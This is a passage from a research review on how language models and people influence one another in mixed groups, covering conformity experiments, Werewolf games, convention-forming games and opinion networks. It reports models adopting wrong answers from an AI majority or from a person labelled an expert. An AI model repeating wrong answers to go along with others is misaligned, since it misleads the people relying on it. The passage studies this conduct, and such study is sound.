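| Six AIs wrong, one human right | 20.0% | 6.9% |
| Seven humans wrong | 11.8% | 7.4% |

When models answered immediately, they followed a wrong AI majority more often than a wrong human one. One human with the right answer seemed to raise the rate at which they followed the wrong majority, from 17.4% to 20.0%. That increase was barely significant (p = 0.045), and Soffer and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. When models reasoned first, the human dissenter lowered the rate slightly, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

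Soffer and colleagues found the same backfire when they divided participants into arbitrary blue and green groups. A correct dissenter from the other group raised the rate at which models followed their own group from 16.4% to 22.5%, a larger effect than the human label had. Models apparently respond to boundaries between groups, and the one between AIs and humans is among the weaker ones.

A lone dissenter has much more effect on people than on language models. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with a unanimous group about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time if one other person answered correctly. In the four largest models that Soffer and colleagues tested, one dissenter lowered the rate only from 7.1% to 6.0% when the answers were unlabelled.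 Smaller models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the dissenters were close to a majority.

Describing a human as an expert can make language models more likely to adopt that person's answer when they change their own. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) showed four models a yes-or-no question with one answer from a human and the opposite answer from another language model. The models changed their original answers in only 4% to 13% of cases. When the prompt described the human as a domain expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were to the human's answer, depending on the type of question. When it described the human as a friend, only 28% to 40% were, so most changes favoured the other model.

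The expert label made models more likely to adopt an answer, whether or not it was right. In another of Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, models gave the same wrong answer as nine unanimous experts on 36.5% of reading questions, compared with 16.0% when the prompt attributed that answer to nine other models. Describing a panel's human member as an expert could therefore give that person more influence over the AI members, but the AI members would also be more likely to repeat the person's mistakes.

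Labels that identify the source of an answer don't always change how often a model is misled by it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o mini read wrong draft answers to questions it could answer correctly alone. It adopted a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the draft came from a "teammate", 25.0% when it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. The differences were not significant, but each condition had only 64 questions, and none of the labels described a human.

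These findings also go out of date quickly. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models the past predictions of a human expert and an algorithm, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In 2024, most of the models bet on the algorithm too often, even though they had rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly. The researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which were much better at choosing the stronger predictor and gave trust ratings close to neutral. Soffer and colleagues used models with at most 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so today's leading models may treat a human dissenter differently.

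### One person among seven models

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* put a person into live discussions with an AI majority, whereas no real person spoke in the label experiments. The study compared games of Werewolf in which one of the eight players was a person with games played entirely by models. Two players are secretly werewolves, and the group votes each day on whom to remove. The other six include a seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a witch, who can save one player and poison another during the game.

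| Side | Wins with a person on that side | Wins in the all-model comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers and their allies | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

The researchers describe the outcomes as similar in direction to those of the all-model games. The closest match was in survival time when the person was on the villagers' side, where the averages differed by at most 0.05 rounds. The win rates differed more, but neither difference is statistically significant, and ten games per side are too few to establish similarity. For example, seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

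If people do change the results, the effect might well be larger among the werewolves, because a human werewolf is one of two players who choose a victim together each night, while a person on the villagers' side is one of six. The werewolves' win rate was 35 points higher with a person on their side than in the comparison games, and the villagers' win rate was 20 points lower with one on theirs.

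The prompts published with the study do not identify the human player to the models, so the games do not test deference to people. Win rates also cannot separate the effect of a person's arguments from the effect of their vote. In one published transcript, the human player, a villager, accused a player who was a werewolf, and the group then voted that player out with six of the eight votes. Three models had named the same suspect before the person spoke, and the result would have been the same without the person's vote.

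## Groups of 24 in which the share of AI members was varied

Carro and colleagues' mixed groups always had one person and two models, so their results cannot show the effect of adding more AI members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Lin Chen, Ziyi Liu and colleagues varied the number of AI agents in groups of 24 from none to 18. Each group had to agree on a way to describe an abstract shape. Members agreed slightly more with three agents in the group than with none, and much less with eight or twelve. With 18 agents, agreement recovered, but the ideas that survived came from the agents.

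### A group result without a vote

Every group described the same tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The score determined the pay for that round, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2. The human members came from Chinese universities and knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in the group. The AI members were all copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that can read images.

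A shared description is a group result, even though nobody voted and no rule combined the sentences into one, because it works as a convention. Baronchelli (2018) explains in *The emergence of consensus* that conventions such as money and language can arise without a central authority, and that they last because anyone who abandons them alone ends up worse off. If most members of a group call the figure a sitting rabbit, a member who keeps writing about triangles loses money with almost every partner, and so has a reason to switch.

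### Agreement at each AI share

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with a program that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. They used it to compare the final sentences of all 276 pairs of members, then averaged the similarity scores. Two identical sentences score 1.

| AI share | People | Agents | Expected rounds with an AI partner, per person | Final agreement | Change from all-human group |
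|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 5 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 14 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 21 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 31 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The study's main weakness is that each row represents only one group. The rise at 12.5% has a p-value of 0.001, but the test treats the members of a group as independent, even though they influenced one another for 40 rounds. The test does not show that another group with three agents would also do better than another all-human group.

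The dip at the middle shares may be partly arithmetic. Suppose that people and agents never influence each other, that any two members of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and that any person and agent have a similarity of 0.5. Average agreement would then be 0.73 with three agents, 0.66 with eight, 0.64 with twelve and 0.68 with 18. It falls and recovers because mixed pairs are most common when the group is evenly divided. This effect can't explain why the group with three agents did better than the all-human group, or why agreement was lowest at a one-third share rather than at one half. But it makes a high score at 75% weak evidence that people and agents agreed, since more than half the pairs in that group were two agents.

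### Who moved, and whose words survived

Better evidence comes from how far each member moved. Chen and colleagues took the average of the agents' sentences in round 1 and the average of the people's. With distance defined as one minus similarity, a member's movement is

movement = (distance from first sentence to the other side's starting average) − (distance from last sentence to the same average)

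A positive value means the member ended up closer to where the other side began. With three agents in the group, the agents moved further on average than the people (0.82 compared with 0.58), though three agents are too few for a reliable comparison. At every higher AI share, people moved significantly further. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person would have moved further than a randomly chosen agent 81% of the time when agents made up one third of the group, 90% when they made up half and 95% when they made up three quarters.

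The researchers also traced the words that were still in use at the end. They took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted how often agents and people had used it in the three rounds beginning with its first appearance. If those counts are u_A and u_H, and the two sides' shares of the group are p_A and p_H, the agents' score for the word is

score = (u_A / p_A) / (u_A / p_A + u_H / p_H)

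Dividing by the shares adjusts for group size, so a score of 50% means that agents and people used the word equally often per head. At a one-third AI share, the agents' average score was 60.7%, meaning that an agent used a typical surviving word about 1.5 times as often as a person did in those early rounds. Since there were twice as many people as agents, the agents accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses, more than their third of the group. The paper incorrectly describes the 60.7% as the share of the final words that agents contributed.

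Even 44% may overstate the agents' influence on people. A word counts as surviving if anyone used it in each of the last five rounds, so eight agents that repeat themselves can make a word survive even if no person adopts it. This matters most in the groups that were one-third AI, where agreement was lowest.

A similar score covers concepts, which are whole sentences grouped by meaning. The published ratios imply that agents scored about 36% when they made up one-third of the group, so people still supplied more of the ideas per head. When agents made up 75% of the group, they scored 100%. No person had used any of the surviving concepts in the three rounds starting with its first appearance, although six people write at most 18 sentences in three rounds.

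The descriptions also changed as the share of AI members rose. Common words in the final descriptions included "rabbit" and "sit" at 12.5%, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" at 75%. Another language model rated from 0 to 1 how far each sentence compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues argue that geometric descriptions are harder to remember and harder for newcomers to adopt, but they did not test whether anyone could pick out the figure from either kind of description.

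### Why people moved further than the agents

The agents' first sentences were much more alike than the people's, as one would expect from copies of one model. A person who met several agents therefore heard much the same description each time, while other people's descriptions varied more. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors.

The agents also changed less from round to round. Chen and colleagues measured adoption, which is how much closer a member's sentence moves to a partner's, and persistence, which is how similar a member's sentence is to their own previous one. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more than agents did. In the last 20 rounds, persistence rose by 0.143 for people but only 0.059 for agents, which had been steadier from the start. Agents may have adopted less partly because some of their partners were other agents, whose sentences were already similar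 to theirs.

Individual agents do not seem to have been unusually persuasive. In a separate analysis, the researchers scored every member by how often their partners' sentences moved towards their own. People's and agents' scores did not differ significantly at any AI share. The agents' advantage seems to have come from many members influencing their partners in the same direction.

The researchers tested this explanation with three more groups, each with 16 new people and eight agents. In two of them, they added an instruction telling the agents either to imitate their partners or to keep their own wording. In the third, they used a smaller version of the model. The last column shows the agents' concept score divided by their word score, so a low number means the agents influenced the wording more than the ideas.

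| Agents at a one-third share | Final agreement | Concept score ÷ word score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| More accommodating | no significant change | 0.34 |
| More persistent | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Persistent agents gained influence over the ideas relative to the wording, but the group agreed less. Accommodating agents had less influence over the ideas, yet they did not bring the group together. The weaker model changed agreement the most, raising it above the all-human group's level. Chen and colleagues think this happened because the model could not describe the figure consistently, which left people free to converge with one another. Changing the model at a fixed AI share altered agreement by 0.19, almost as much as the largest difference between any two AI shares (0.22). An AI share of one third is therefore not disruptive in itself, though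 each result again comes from a single group.

### Resistance to partners who seemed to be AI

After the game, participants looked back at nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. Willingness was 0.46 points lower when they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how close the sentence was to their own and to the group's average. Participants were more willing to adopt sentences closer to the group's average.

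This resistance appeared at AI shares up to one half. At 75%, it reversed, and people were more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took for AI. They also agreed significantly less with the group's final description than people in the 12.5% group did. Chen and colleagues conclude that people conformed without being persuaded. However, the game paid people to match their partners, and at 75% nearly four in five partners were agents. Someone who cared only about the money would have adopted the agents' description too. The reversal is also based on the answers of six people.

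People may also have taken a partner for an AI because they disliked a geometric description, in which case the style of the sentence could explain both the guess and the low rating. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this problem by assigning the labels. Their 2,234 participants played in groups of three, in which at least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points. All the players were people, but the others saw some of them labelled as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. The gap was £0.22 per round when most players had the human label but £0.12 when most had the AI label, and it did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

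Labelling a member as AI may matter less when nobody can see what each member did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a computer-controlled player contributed to a shared fund, and the people saw only the group's total. Labelling the fourth player as AI rather than human changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, if at all.

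People can also be badly wrong about who is an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked in groups of three by text chat without being told that some teammates were AI. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human teammates as AI. If people in such a group resisted teammates who seemed to be AI, they would resist humans almost as often, so this would do little to protect human views.

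### Opinions spreading through a network

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, obtained a different result with equal numbers of people and AI agents. They arranged 25 positions in a five-by-five grid and gave each a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. A participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. New participants then took over the positions, eight times in all. The AI participants were instances of Grok-4-Fast.

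The researchers coded each statement as +1 (for), 0 (neutral or mixed) or −1 (against) and used the variance of these values to measure polarisation. The variance is close to 1 when the network is split almost evenly between the two sides. They also calculated the correlation between each position's value and the average value of its neighbours, which is high when similar opinions cluster.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation with neighbours |
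|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half AI | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network ended up the least polarised, whereas Chen and colleagues found that agreement fell when half the members were agents. One possible reason is that each participant rewrote one statement and left, so nobody stayed long enough to defend a position, and agents could not wear people down by repeating themselves over 40 rounds. The instruction to choose what the group would accept also favoured convergence. When the researchers instead asked agents in AI-only networks for their own opinions, final polarisation was 0.57 rather than 0.36.

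The difference between the networks could easily be chance. The published confidence interval for the 21 AI-only runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If the other networks vary as much, the gap of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

Polarisation can also be low without a compromise. In the mixed network, statements against the claim disappeared, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. With only those two positions left, a variance of 0.20 corresponds to a split of about 18 to 7. Losing one side of the argument would be a failure on a panel meant to record what people think.

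### Other models and other tasks

All of Chen and colleagues' agents came from one model family, but GPT-5 also showed their geometric style in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). That study used a similar game played in pairs, where one partner described a tangram and the other had to pick it out of ten. Pairs of people compared the tangram to a real thing in 68% of their descriptions, while pairs of AIs did so in 5%.

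| Pair | Correct choices at the start | Correct choices at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% |
| One person and one AI | 54% | about 70% |

Geometric descriptions worked very well between AIs. Mixed pairs struggled, and people often suggested short names that the AI did not take up. When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use brief comparisons as people do, mixed pairs became more accurate but still did worse than pairs of people. So differences in how people and models interpret the figures may make it harder for them to agree, even when their styles match.

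The share of AI members at which a group changes course probably depends on the model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) took groups of AI agents that had already settled on a name and added a minority that always used another. The share needed to overturn the convention varied with the model and the name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar test of twelve models. It could estimate a threshold for only seven, and none of those thresholds fell within the human range of 21% to 25%.

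Chen and colleagues recommend low AI shares where people should keep setting a group's norms, and middle shares where a group needs to avoid agreeing too soon. The evidence for these recommendations is limited, because the study had only one group at each share and used a task in which no description was right or wrong and little was at stake. People who judge medical cases or school essays on a panel have reasons to hold out that the players in this game did not have.

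A different task gives firmer support to the finding that people adapt while agents do not. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 repeatedly chose between two roads that each became slower as more members used them. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that others might switch to it. The researchers ran eight groups at each of three shares of AI members.

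| AI share | People who took the named road | Agents who took it | People's average journey | Agents' average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 2% or less | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 50% | 83% | 2% or less | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 75% | 91% | 2% or less | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

The agents, all copies of a small GPT-5.4 model, kept avoiding the named road even though it was faster. People increasingly took it, and when agents outnumbered people three to one, people's journeys were little more than half as long as the agents'. In the description game, members earned more by matching the majority, so adapting meant giving up their own descriptions. On the roads, members gained by doing the opposite of the majority, so the agents' uniformity helped the people.
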